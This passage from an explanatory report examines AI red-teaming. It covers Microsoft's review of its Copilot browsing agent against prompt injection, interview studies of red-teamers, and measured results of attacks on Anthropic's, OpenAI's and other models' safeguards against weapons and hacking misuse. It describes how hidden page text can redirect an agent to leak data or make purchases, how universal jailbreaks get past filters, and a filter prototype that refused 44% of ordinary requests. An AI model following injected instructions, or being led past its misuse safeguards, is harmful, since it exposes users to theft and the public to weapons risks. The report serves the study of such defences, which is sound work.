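The team then identifies what could go wrong, a step that Microsoft calls mapping. In 2025, Microsoft listed impact assessments among its mapping methods, along with red-teaming and customer feedback. In the 2026 report, Microsoft refers to "risk assessments" of products instead of impact assessments. Some students in Johnson and Heidari's role-play used the company's impact assessment template.

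According to *Principles and approach*, Microsoft's web page summarising the case, the team mapped prompt injection and privacy risks for Browse with Copilot. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a model will read, like the white text in the invented applicant's CV. The model receives the user's request together with the text of the page it is browsing, and may mistake that text for a request. A scammer could use this to make the agent disclose private information or buy something the user didn't want.

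Some products also need what the company calls a Sensitive Use review. Microsoft requires one if a product's foreseeable use or misuse could:

- seriously affect a person's legal status or opportunities in life, for example by deciding who gets healthcare first;
- cause significant physical or psychological injury;
- restrict human rights, as cameras in public spaces might do by discouraging protests.

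Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI runs these reviews and can add requirements to the standard ones. Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and schedules meetings, needed a review because it can take actions for its user. Browse with Copilot probably met the criteria for the same reason.

During such a review of Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, the reviewers and the product team recognised that people often leave out important details. Someone asking about calf pain might not mention a recent long-haul flight, which would make a blood clot more likely. The team therefore designed the product to ask follow-up questions. A red team trying to trick the chatbot could easily have missed this problem, because it arises when users ask honest questions.

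The Office of Responsible AI partly serves as the forum that Watkins and colleagues recommend. Its staff do not build the products they review, but they work for the company that wants to sell those products.

### Testing and protecting the browsing agent

Product teams do some red-teaming, while a central group, the AI Red Team, tests the highest-risk products. Microsoft says that testers tried realistic attacks on Browse with Copilot and that the developers added several layers of safeguards.

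The safeguards are easier to examine in Actions in Edge, a very similar feature that Microsoft released as a preview in October 2025. It was probably an early version of Browse with Copilot. Microsoft's *Considerations for Safe Agentic Browsing* (2025) reports that researchers, including the company's own security teams, had already taken control of early browsing agents in demonstrations.

The agent could use only sites on an approved list unless the user allowed others. A second model checked whether each site seemed relevant to the task, and the browser asked the user about any that didn't. The agent also needed permission to continue on sensitive sites, such as those for banking or health. It could not use saved passwords, download files or give a website access to the camera.

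The limits on passwords and downloads are the easiest to trust, because they reduce the damage even if nobody notices the attack. The permission requests are weaker, because a user who has approved many of them in a short time may stop reading them.

Microsoft was still testing two further defences and said it would report on both. Spotlighting marks text from outside sources so that the model can distinguish it from the user's instructions. Task Tracker monitors the model's internal activity for signs that reading a page has diverted it from the user's task. In the 2026 report, Microsoft lists spotlighting among its defences and describes Task Tracker as a research advance, but gives no success rate for either.

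Microsoft's *New in Edge for Business* (2026) announced a limited preview of the feature, in which administrators choose the sites where the agent can work and users can pause or stop it. A limited release reduces the number of people an undiscovered flaw could harm.

Prompt injection remains an open problem. On its support page, Microsoft calls Browse with Copilot experimental, warns that hidden instructions on web pages may affect it, and recommends monitoring it closely. This is honest advice, but people often delegate a task so that they can do something else instead of monitoring it.

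To tell how much the safeguards helped, outsiders would need comparable attack success rates from before and after the developers added them. Neither the case summary nor the 2026 report includes those figures.

### What the red team learned from 100 products

Microsoft's AI Red Team described its methods in January 2025 in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. The team breaks each test into five parts: the system, the actor, the actor's techniques, the weakness those techniques exploit, and the impact. For a browsing agent, the actor might be a scammer who controls a website, the weakness might be that the model mistakes page text for instructions, and the impact might be a leak of private data.

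The team imitates hostile actors and also ordinary users who run into a failure by accident. In one case, it examined how a chatbot responded to a person in distress.

One of the paper's eight lessons is to start with what a system can do and where people will use it. Poor medical advice from a model matters more in a health service than in a tool for writing poems. Another lesson is that attackers rarely need advanced mathematics, because simple tricks often work and take fewer resources. The team also warns that AI products still have ordinary software flaws, such as a security hole it found in an outdated component of a video-processing application.

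The team uses software to make more attempts than people could by hand, and has released its main tool, PyRIT, for others to use. But the team argues that people are still essential for deciding what to test and for judging harms that depend on culture, emotion or specialist knowledge. It also finds harms such as bias harder to measure than security flaws, partly because people disagree about what counts as harmful.

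The last lesson is that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete. The team doesn't expect any technical advance to guarantee safety. It recommends repeated rounds of attack and repair to make attacks cost more than they are worth. If stealing $100 takes $20 of effort, the theft is profitable. A safeguard that raises the cost to $150 should deter most thieves, though a determined one could still get through.

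This is a sensible goal, but it works less well against people who want to cause harm for its own sake, or who can reuse one successful attack on thousands of victims. A company could measure its progress toward the goal by reporting how many hours skilled testers need to break each version of a product. Microsoft does not report this in its 2026 account of the red team's work.

### What changed between the two reports

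Between the two reports, Microsoft rewrote its Responsible AI Standard, the internal rulebook for this process. The new version has one chapter for AI that the company develops and another for other companies' AI applications that it uses or offers to the public. If Microsoft bought the hypothetical hiring chatbot, for example, the second chapter would require staff to monitor it, plan for incidents, and assess how their use of it could cause harm.

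The Standard now also separates core requirements from those for particular situations, such as the extra requirements for agents and for chatbots that hold personal conversations and remember them. This lets the company add requirements for a new kind of product without rewriting the rest.

Microsoft's emphasis has changed mainly in timing. In 2025 it concentrated on reviews before deployment, while in 2026 it describes a shift from "release and point-in-time assessments toward continuous governance". This difference is easy to exaggerate, because in 2024 the company already required teams to collect feedback and handle problems after release, and the team behind Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office software, reviewed risks before each new version.

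Many of Microsoft's recent changes make it easier to repeat checks. The company has added logging requirements and written response plans for 13 incident topics. It has also released RAMPART, a tool that turns a red team's findings into tests that engineers can rerun whenever they change a product. Rerunning them is useful because an agent that once resisted an attack may fail after engineers replace its underlying model. But the tests cover only problems that somebody has already thought of.

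The company also did more reviews and more red-teaming. Teams submitted more than 1,300 generative AI cases for review in 2024 and nearly 2,500 between July 2025 and June 2026. The AI Red Team carried out 67 operations in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025.

A hundred operations would equal only 4% of 2,500 reviews, so most products probably reached users without a test by the central team. The share of products that were red-teamed at all could be higher than 4%, because one operation may cover several products and product teams also run their own tests. The two counts also cover periods that differ by six months.

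### Cases with measured results

The clearest before-and-after figures concern Phi, a family of small language models. Its developers repeatedly trained a model, measured its behaviour, had the red team attack it, and used the failures to choose new training examples. Microsoft reports that after several rounds, the Phi-3 models produced 75% less harmful content on average. That figure is hard to interpret without the starting rate, because a fall from 40% to 10% leaves a much more dangerous model than a fall from 4% to 1%.

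The red team then found that, in 27% of test prompts, a version of Phi-4 inferred sensitive attributes, such as personality or country of origin, from a recording of someone's voice. The rate fell to 0.4% when the developers gave the model a standing instruction not to make such inferences.

This is good evidence that the instruction works under test conditions. But Microsoft released the model openly, so anyone who downloads it can leave the instruction out. The 0.4% is therefore weak evidence about products built without the instruction.

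The 2026 report has fewer numbers but describes a case about image generators in detail. Testers noticed that MAI-Image-1 sometimes added children when the user had not asked for any, such as in a picture of people on a trampoline. In response, the team made the filter stricter and accepted that it would block some harmless images.

For the next version, Microsoft states that the safety system blocked all sexualised or exploitative content involving children, but it doesn't state how many attempts the testers made. Without that number, readers can't work out how high the failure rate could still be.

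### Problems found after release

In 2025, the Microsoft Security Response Center, which investigates reported flaws, received more than 11,000 submissions. More than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Microsoft classified 28% of the cases as "not a vulnerability" and 13%, or roughly 80, as "AI-derived harm". Microsoft doesn't say how serious those 80 were or which products they involved.

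In one case, outside researchers found that an attacker could use Copilot to open files without leaving the usual record in a customer's audit log. Microsoft still had other records of the activity. It searched more than 90 million security logs, found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw or harmed a customer, and fixed the logging.

This case supports review after release, because the checks before release had not prevented the problem. It is also one of the few cases in which the company looked for real-world harm and reported the result, although outsiders cannot repeat the search.

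Microsoft said that every AI incident in 2024 involved deliberate misuse and that none came from a malfunction or ordinary use. This may be true of the events it classified as incidents. But a person who follows bad advice from a chatbot may never realise that the advice was wrong, let alone report it. A company's security staff are more likely to notice attacks on its systems.

Trials of a tool for radiologists came closer to measuring benefits in normal use. Smart Impression drafts the summary at the end of a radiology report. A Sensitive Use review led to safeguards such as a required sign-off by the radiologist. More than 100 radiologists tried the tool on 40,000 reports in a private preview. By the end of a later public preview, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three-quarters with minor edits or none.

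Those figures are evidence that the drafts were useful, but not that they were accurate. A busy radiologist might accept a draft that leaves out a small tumour. In a better test, other radiologists would compare the scans with a random sample of the accepted summaries and with summaries that radiologists wrote without the tool.

### Whether outsiders can judge the programme

Microsoft chooses which cases to publish, and every product case study in the two reports ends with a release. The case studies therefore don't show how a review stops a product, or whether one ever has. Microsoft says its staff cannot deploy other companies' applications for uses it has restricted, but does not say how often this rule has blocked a deployment. The company also keeps most of its completed assessments private.

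Most of the programme-wide figures measure activity. Microsoft has handled more than 1,900 Sensitive Use submissions since 2019, including over 450 in the latest year. These counts show that employees use the process, but not how often reviewers rejected a product or required changes to it.

The table lists figures that would help outsiders judge whether the programme works.

| Figure | What Microsoft provides |
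|---|---|
| Share of assessments that led to a change | None |
| Share that led to a delay | None |
| Share that led to a refusal | None |
| Share of red-team findings fixed before release | None |
| Failure rates before and after a fix | A few examples, mainly for Phi |
| Serious problems that reviewers missed | Total cases after release, without a link to earlier reviews |
| Harm to users before and after a change | None across the programme |

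Even a refusal rate would be hard to interpret, because a low rate might mean that reviewers approve almost everything or that employees drop bad ideas before submitting them. Publishing the reasons for a random sample of decisions would help distinguish these explanations.

Outside checks provide some reassurance. Over the latest year, Microsoft worked with ten firms on general AI risks and red-teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes on specialised dangers such as biological and cyber weapons. Microsoft cites these collaborations as evidence of rigour, but its report does not include the testers' findings. Independent auditors have also certified several products under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certificate covers how the company manages risks, so a certified product can still cause harm.

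Microsoft probably has much of the missing information already. In 2024 it introduced a central tool that tracks whether teams have completed the requirements. By 2026 it was developing its internal tools to combine risk assessments, red-team tests, measurements and incident data so that managers could follow trends. It could use those records to count how many reviews led to a change and how many problems reported after release had already been noticed in review.

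## What red-teamers say about their work inside organisations

Microsoft wrote the account of its own red team. In anonymous interviews, red-teamers tell researchers about things that companies rarely publish, such as a manager ordering testers to stop.

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it. They recruited through networks such as LinkedIn and WeChat, then asked early participants to suggest others. The participants were aged 19 to 35, only two were women, and more than half had under a year's experience. Five were university researchers, and most of the others worked at technology companies. Only one was a product manager, so the study includes little from the managers whom other participants complained about.

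### Late tests and narrow tasks

Testing usually came late. Eleven participants said it started after developers had built the software, and four described tests just before release. One engineer's team tested an app for trying on make-up and clothes virtually by simulating a crowd of users sending the AI tricky questions. At first the app fell short of Apple's App Store standard. A finding at that stage can delay the launch, and the engineer said there was a running joke that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides. *PersonaTeaming* (2026), a study of a tool that uses invented characters to vary attacks, also describes red-teaming as competing for time in release schedules.

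Few participants had studied the people who would use the product. When the researchers asked whom the testing was meant to protect, participants gave vague answers, such as teenagers or "only consumers" of a shopping platform. Research on users can reveal problems, as it did for a team building a therapy chatbot. Psychologists advised the team, and their standard questionnaires were sound, but users often became confused or dissatisfied when a chatbot sent the questionnaires, so the team shortened them.

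Some testers had little say over what to look for. One worked at a social media company where an AI system writes comments under people's posts. He and his colleagues each had their own list of keywords to monitor, and their meetings covered only those words. Another tested a government chatbot against a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms. A keyword check is quick and easy to repeat, but it will miss an insult that uses none of the listed words.

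Most participants also distrusted automated tools. Eleven had high hopes for them but did not rely on the ones available, which they found inaccurate or poorly suited to their work. One tester, however, needed false news stories to feed to a model and could not find enough convincing ones online, so he had ChatGPT rewrite each story in several versions. His team adopted the method. The finding about automated tools is probably the most out of date, because AI tools have improved a great deal since the study came out in November 2025.

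### Why problems go unfound or unfixed

Ren, Cheon and Li describe three organisational dynamics that weaken red-teaming: resistance, inertia and "mediocracy".

Organisational resistance occurs when a red team finds a serious problem and the organisation refuses or delays the necessary change. One participant's team, testing weather-prediction software, broke into the underlying system, paused the sensors connected to the AI, and generated false reports of disasters. Managers initially thought the reports might be useful for publicity, but later became furious and ordered the team to stop the attacks. The tester said the flaw was in the system's architecture and the defenders had no way to fix it. Another tester said that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the defenders should win to avoid trouble later.

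The researchers heard only the testers' side of these stories. If the weather sensors were in public use, a manager would have had a good reason to stop a test that switched them off. The published account also doesn't establish whether anyone repaired the system.

Organisational inertia occurs when a red team finds little because of how the organisation directs its work, even though the system may be unsafe. Testers who work closely with developers may know how the model was trained, and so attack it in ways the developers expect. One manager told testers to use their imaginations and avoid attacks already documented online, because engineers would have fixed those. It is risky to assume that known attacks no longer work, and Microsoft built its RAMPART tool to rerun them.

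Under organisational mediocracy, a company fixes only enough to stay out of trouble. An engineer at a shopping platform said that safety violations were common in the industry and regulators were unlikely to single out her company. It therefore aimed to be "the second least" compliant. She thought being the safest would give customers a worse experience.

Inertia mainly prevents red-teamers from finding problems, while resistance prevents changes. Mediocracy allows some changes, but not for harms that regulators are unlikely to punish. All three can be hard to see from outside the organisation. For example, a short list of findings could come from a safe product or from a red team whose managers had steered it away from the worst problems.

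### Who does the unpleasant work

Red-teamers often had little authority. In one government project, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers on the blue team. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

At the shopping platform, men who were uncomfortable reviewing AI-generated pornography moved to other work or left. Managers gradually gave the task to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. This account comes mainly from one woman, so it is evidence that this division of labour can develop but not that it is common.

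Most of the participants' companies offered no formal psychological support. One tester said staff had to take responsibility for their own mental health. Automation does not entirely remove the psychological burden, because people still have to label harmful material to train the tools.

There is little research on how red-teaming affects the people who do it. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) therefore draws on studies of other content workers, who suffer severe emotional strain from repeated exposure to harmful material. The strain on red-teamers may be as bad or worse, because they also have to act out the harmful behaviour.

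*When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) proposes protections adapted from other professions, including more secure employment and "de-roling", in which a tester deliberately steps out of the attacker's role after a session. Practitioners in the *PersonaTeaming* study said writing attacks for a third-person character gave them more emotional distance than writing in the first person.

### How researchers build test sets

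Much red-teaming uses datasets of prompts or conversations meant to provoke harmful responses. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse such datasets. Fifteen were PhD students and only three came from industry. The participants worked in eight countries, and all had a background in computer science.

Twenty of the 22 treated red-teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts for many different attacks that worked. They paid less attention to who might be harmed and how. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues conclude that this approach overlooks context, the type of interaction and the kind of user.

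Whether an answer is harmful can depend on context. One participant struggled to classify prompts about smoking cannabis because the law differed between his home country and the place where he was working. Another described asking a model whether using a phone for a long time would affect his eyesight. In English, the model replied harshly that it would inevitably ruin his vision, but in Chinese it dismissed the worry and encouraged him to keep using the phone.

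Nineteen of the participants tested only single messages, which could miss failures that emerge over a longer conversation. A model may refuse an openly dangerous request but answer it when the user hides the purpose and builds up to the request over several messages. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite an experiment in which certain models were 71% more vulnerable after a five-turn conversation in English.

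Participants also rarely specified who would use the model. They tended to imagine a generic user, although advice that is harmless to most adults could be dangerous for a child. None had worked on red-teaming with experts outside computer science.

Researchers who reuse a dataset tend to inherit its gaps. Ten participants had built on existing datasets, and most accepted the definitions of harm that came with them. One complained that many prompts in AdvBench differed only superficially, which supports Kaur's warning that its 520 prompts amount to far fewer independent ones. Another removed 100 copyright prompts from the HarmBench benchmark because he disagreed with their labels, so a score on his version would not be directly comparable with one on the original.

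### What interviews can and cannot establish

In both studies, many participants worked from categories that somebody else had drawn up, and few studied real users. Both groups generally trusted human judgement more than automated tools, but the dataset builders often used AI graders because they had too many responses to read. One competition produced more than two million chats.

Company testers and PhD students both tend to overlook users, even though PhD students have no product launch to protect. Giving company testers more time and independence may therefore not be enough to make them study users. However, both research teams study how people interact with computers, so they were especially likely to notice this omission.

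Interviews are a good way to learn how people do a job and what gets in their way. One credible account can also show that something can happen, such as a manager halting a successful attack. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues chose interviews partly because red-teaming is often confidential and therefore hard to observe. They based their questions on participants' published work to reduce the risk that participants would idealise what they remembered.

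Two of the 17 participants in China described pressure to let the blue team win, but interviews like these can't show how common such pressure is. If researchers had chosen the 17 at random, this result would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 1.5% to 36%. The sample was not random, and both of these testers worked for outsourcing firms. Both also talked about AI weather alerts, so they may have been describing the same project.

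The interviews also can't show how much harm poor red-teaming causes. To estimate that, researchers would have to track what happened to users of similar products, some better tested than others.

An experiment can test some of the testers' complaints about narrow tasks. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) had an AI model attack five models, including itself, and varied only the attacker's instructions. Against GLM-5.2, the largest of the five, 13.9% of attacks succeeded when the instructions named physical harm in general, but only 5.3% when they named a specific physical harm. For psychological harm, attacks across all five models succeeded slightly more often with the most specific instructions (22.7%) than with the most general ones (20.7%). A narrow task can therefore hide problems, but doesn't always. Human testers might also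 respond to instructions differently from an AI attacker.

### The charge of "security theater"

In January 2024, Feffer and colleagues warned that AI red-teaming could become security theatre, a measure that reassures people without making them safer. They complained that people were presenting it as an answer to every worry about AI safety without agreeing on its aims, methods or reporting.

Red-teamers found harmful behaviour in all six exercises examined, but none of the exercises led to a decision not to release the model. Developers may have fixed the problems before release, so this alone doesn't show that the exercises were just for show. But developers often disclosed too little about the fixes for outsiders to tell whether they were adequate.

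Feffer and colleagues also warned that an internal team may never recommend blocking a release, because its employer wants to sell the product. An external team may be more willing to do so, but it usually has no power to enforce its recommendation. The outsourced tester of the weather software was in much the same position.

Published research had gaps too. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 104 papers and found that 69 dealt only with outputs that people disagree about, such as hate speech. Only 19 focused on harms that the reviewers considered unacceptable in any context, such as revealing private information.

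Developers' public responses to such research were mostly muted. In one exception, researchers found a way to get ChatGPT to reveal its training data and told OpenAI, then published their paper 90 days later. Only after publication did OpenAI make the data harder to extract.

Feffer and colleagues criticised red-teaming less harshly than the phrase "security theater" suggests. In all six cases, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. The researchers also accepted that companies might be using it effectively in private. They mainly objected to treating it as proof of safety.

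Their criticism describes red-teaming up to 2023. At the end of 2024, *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) still found it unclear how many of the problems red teams identified had been mitigated. Some developers have since published results from before and after a fix, as Microsoft did for its Phi models.

### Reporting guidance since 2024

Feffer and colleagues proposed that every report on a red-team exercise should include at least:

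- the resources it used;
- whether it met goals set beforehand;
- what the organisation did about the findings;
- what other tests the system had undergone.

In April 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC registered a project for a technical specification on AI red-teaming, which will cover terminology, choice of risks, planning and methods. A companion document on testing systems that generate text will also cover how to interpret and document results. Singapore proposed the companion document, according to SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems*. ISO/IEC lists it as an approved work item with a draft from a working group, so it is not yet a finished standard.

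Majumdar and colleagues propose a standard form for reporting flaws, and centres that would forward each report to everyone it concerns. Meta, for example, could subscribe to reports about Llama 3.3. They also want legal protection for people who test systems in good faith. Testers can lose access to a system even without a lawsuit. One of the dataset builders said that OpenAI had cut off their lab's access for violating its terms of use, because their red-teaming generated harmful content.

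*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) recommends copying cybersecurity, where the red team and the host organisation agree on the goals, rules and reporting requirements. The host would also have to keep the red team informed about the status of disclosure. With such an agreement, the managers of the weather project might at least have had to explain why they stopped the test.

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that some red-teaming is only meant to show that a problem exists, and one good example can do that without numbers. They ask for precise definitions and valid measurements when an organisation wants to compare attack success rates.

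For their 2026 study, Feffer and colleagues also reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, and found that reporting of the instructions given to testers was uneven. Some reports included the full instructions, others withheld them to prevent misuse, and others mentioned red-teaming without describing the instructions at all. Where publishing the exact text would be dangerous, the researchers recommend describing its main features, such as how specific it was about the risk and whether it gave examples. Readers could then at least tell whether testers had been free to explore or had been checking a list of keywords.

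## Red-teaming, fixing and retesting safeguards against misuse

The best measurements of red-teaming come from tests of safeguards meant to stop people from using a model to make weapons or break into computers. Testers attack the safeguards, developers fix the weaknesses found, and testers try again. If the testers record how long they tried and how often they succeeded in each round, the developer can tell whether the system has become harder to break.

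Many of these testers look for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work reliably on nearly every question. These are much more dangerous than a method that gets one answer by luck, because somebody trying to make a chemical weapon would need answers to many questions and probably couldn't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

### Anthropic's filters and the people who attacked them

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters for Anthropic's model, Claude. Both filters are language models. One checks the user's message, and the other checks Claude's answer as it appears and can cut it off partway. Anthropic trained both on artificial conversations, which a model had generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The list permits recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. To cover a new danger, the company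 can extend the list and generate more conversations.

For the first test, Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes paying outsiders to find flaws, and about 183 of them took an active part over two months. Anthropic gave them ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got Claude to answer all ten. The researchers estimate that the testers spent 4,720 hours on this, with a range from 3,242 to 7,417.

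None of the testers succeeded. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Nine of the 113 reports they submitted met that standard on more than six questions. When answers had to match the unguarded model's detail, no report met the standard on more than five.

However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have sold it. A filter that refuses so many requests is also much harder for an attacker to get past.

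The testers also found that the system kept sending text for a short while after a filter had flagged an answer. This delay explained a report that had looked like a universal jailbreak, and testing the filters alone would not have revealed it.

The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. By that standard, the prototype had many gaps, since testers got past it on the easiest question in more than 30 reports.

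Sharma and colleagues defend their goal with a simple model of a multi-step process. Their most successful tester got detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This supports their view that partial success is much less useful than a universal jailbreak, though they call the calculation an illustration rather than an estimate. It treats the steps as independent, and an attacker might find the missing answers in a textbook or get them from another model.

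### The automated test

Anthropic then built a version that refused far less, and tested it with software instead of people. The researchers generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons. Without the filters, 86% of them worked on Claude, compared with 4.4% with the filters.

In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the new version refused 19 more, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. This is small enough that it could be due to chance, though the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The filters also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

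Both success rates depend heavily on the collection of prompts. When the researchers also replayed a sample of the human testers' prompts from the first test, only about 14% worked on a Claude model without filters. The testers had reworded their questions so much to get past the filters that the answers often contained little of the harmful detail. With both of the prototype's filters on, 0.5% of the replayed prompts worked.

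The filters cut successful attacks by a factor of about 20 in one test and 28 in the other, despite very different starting rates of 86% and 14%. The size of the reduction is probably a better guide to the filters' value than either final rate. Neither test shows how well the practical version would resist people who could study it and adapt, because the human testers attacked only the prototype.

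### The public challenge

Anthropic put a filtered version of Claude online from 3 to 10 February 2025 and invited anyone to attack it. This time there were eight questions, all about chemical weapons. Anthropic's updated post, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 339 people got past at least one question. They held more than 300,000 chats over roughly 3,700 hours.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days of the challenge, but four participants did in the last two. One had a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic judged another's to be borderline universal. If the challenge had ended after five days, the company could have reported that nobody had passed all eight levels, even though the system was the same.

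Some of the conditions favoured the attackers. Participants learned from an automated grader whether each answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week. In ordinary use it could investigate people who repeatedly set off the filters, and repair known weaknesses. On the other hand, real attackers can take longer than a week, and the participants had no cash prize to aim for until the third day.

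### Four versions compared

As Anthropic continued to test the filters, attackers learned to exploit the fact that one saw only the question and the other only the answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded with a single filter that reads the answer together with the question. It was harder to fool but used 50% more compute. They then added a lightweight first check that passes only suspicious conversations to a stronger filter, and finally replaced that check with one that reads Claude's internal activity and uses almost no extra compute.

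Paid testers attacked all four versions. In the table, an attack counts as a serious flaw if it got Claude to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Version | Attempts | Serious flaws | Flaws per million attempts | Running cost (older pair = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of filters | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
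| Single filter | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large and credible. The improvement in security is less certain because the testers found so few flaws. If the final version were as weak as the older pair, testers would find 3.7 flaws on average in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none about 12% of the time. The final version's lead over the two-stage version is almost no evidence of better security, since equally weak systems would produce a result that good about half the time.

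The three newer versions together had eight flaws in 993,000 attempts, less than half the older rate. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 20. This is fairly good evidence that the redesign helped, but the calculation treats every attempt as a separate trial, which Kaur warns against when testers adapt. The questions and payments also changed between rounds.

The time testers needed follows a similar pattern. Four attacks on the older pair got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work each. One attack on the single filter did the same after 100 hours. Testers in the paid programme found no such attack on the two-stage version or the final one, although they spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the latter.

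However, Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the programme used substantial effort and automated tools to find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version. The paid programme's failure to find one therefore showed only that its own testers couldn't.

An attack can also get past a filter and still be of limited use. The researchers applied two attack techniques of the kind that had beaten the older filters to a set of difficult science questions. Claude's score fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. A person following instructions that Claude gave under either attack would make many mistakes. But the difference between the two scores suggests that attackers could find techniques that reduce accuracy less.

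### How long government experts need

Anthropic employees designed these filters and wrote both papers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested more than 30 leading systems, provides a more independent measure by recording how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to break the first model's safeguards on questions about biological misuse, using a technique that was already public. Breaking the second model's safeguards took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, because the expert had to invent a new technique.

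This is strong evidence that the second model was better protected, because ordinary variation between attempts is unlikely to explain a 40-fold difference. It is weaker evidence of a general trend, because it covers only two models, which the institute doesn't name and which may have come from different companies.

Progress was also uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the leader of the institute's red team, reported that breaking safeguards took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Companies have concentrated on biology, and some of their filters cover nothing else. Models with openly published weights, which anyone can download and modify, were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Developers of these open models can't fix the copies that people already have.

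By then the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. It warns that getting a model to comply does not always create a danger, because the answers may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to follow.

The published figures from 2026 mostly concern hacking. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request in the test. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reports a time of about six hours for OpenAI's newest chatbot, and probably describes the same test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

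The seven-hour result came from a test about biology and the six-hour result in 2026 from one about hacking, so the lower figure doesn't mean that progress has stalled. Hacking may be harder to guard against, since the same knowledge helps people defend computers.

### Repairs to GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes a more complete cycle of attacking, fixing and retesting. OpenAI first ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks, using more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, and tested the best one on a set of hacking tasks. With the safeguards off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10% of the tasks, and on none after OpenAI improved the safeguards.

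The fall from 10% to zero is good evidence that the fix worked against that attack. Four private red-teaming organisations also tested the system for more than a month, and OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch.

The UK institute tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds, and OpenAI made fixes between rounds. The institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours, and they appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block each reported jailbreak, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

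The institute's testers could read the exact wording of the policy and the safety monitor's reasoning, and they learned immediately how the filters had classified each message. A criminal would not have this help and would probably need longer. Still, if the repairs had removed the underlying weakness, the later rounds should have become much harder, and OpenAI doesn't report that they did. Readers would benefit if the company published how many hours each round took.

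OpenAI says the repaired safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, block about ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as those on earlier models, but can also get in the way of harmless users. It doesn't say how many harmless requests they block.

### Measuring security in dollars

The number of hours experts need to break a safeguard may become a poorer measure of its strength as software takes over the search for jailbreaks, because an attacker with such software pays mainly for computing. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems.

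*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the nonprofit research group FAR.AI, estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four models. It put the cost at $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

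The $14,000 is a minimum that the researchers calculated from the number of failed attempts. The technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes tests of 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 expert-guided ones. As with the 3/*n* rule, a run of failures only puts an upper limit on how often attacks succeed. FAR.AI says the result is "not a certificate of safety".

The UK institute's work on GPT-5.6 is a good reason to take that warning seriously. In the same month that FAR.AI reported finding no universal jailbreak for the model, OpenAI disclosed that the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every round. The two teams may have tested slightly different versions, and the institute had much better access. But a buyer who saw only the leaderboard would have had a much more favourable view of the model.

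The leaderboard is more useful for comparing models, because each faced the same attacks. A gap between $58 and more than $14,000 is too large to be explained by small differences in testing. It also suggests that the developers of the weaker models could improve them by adopting defences their competitors already use.

### Open competitions

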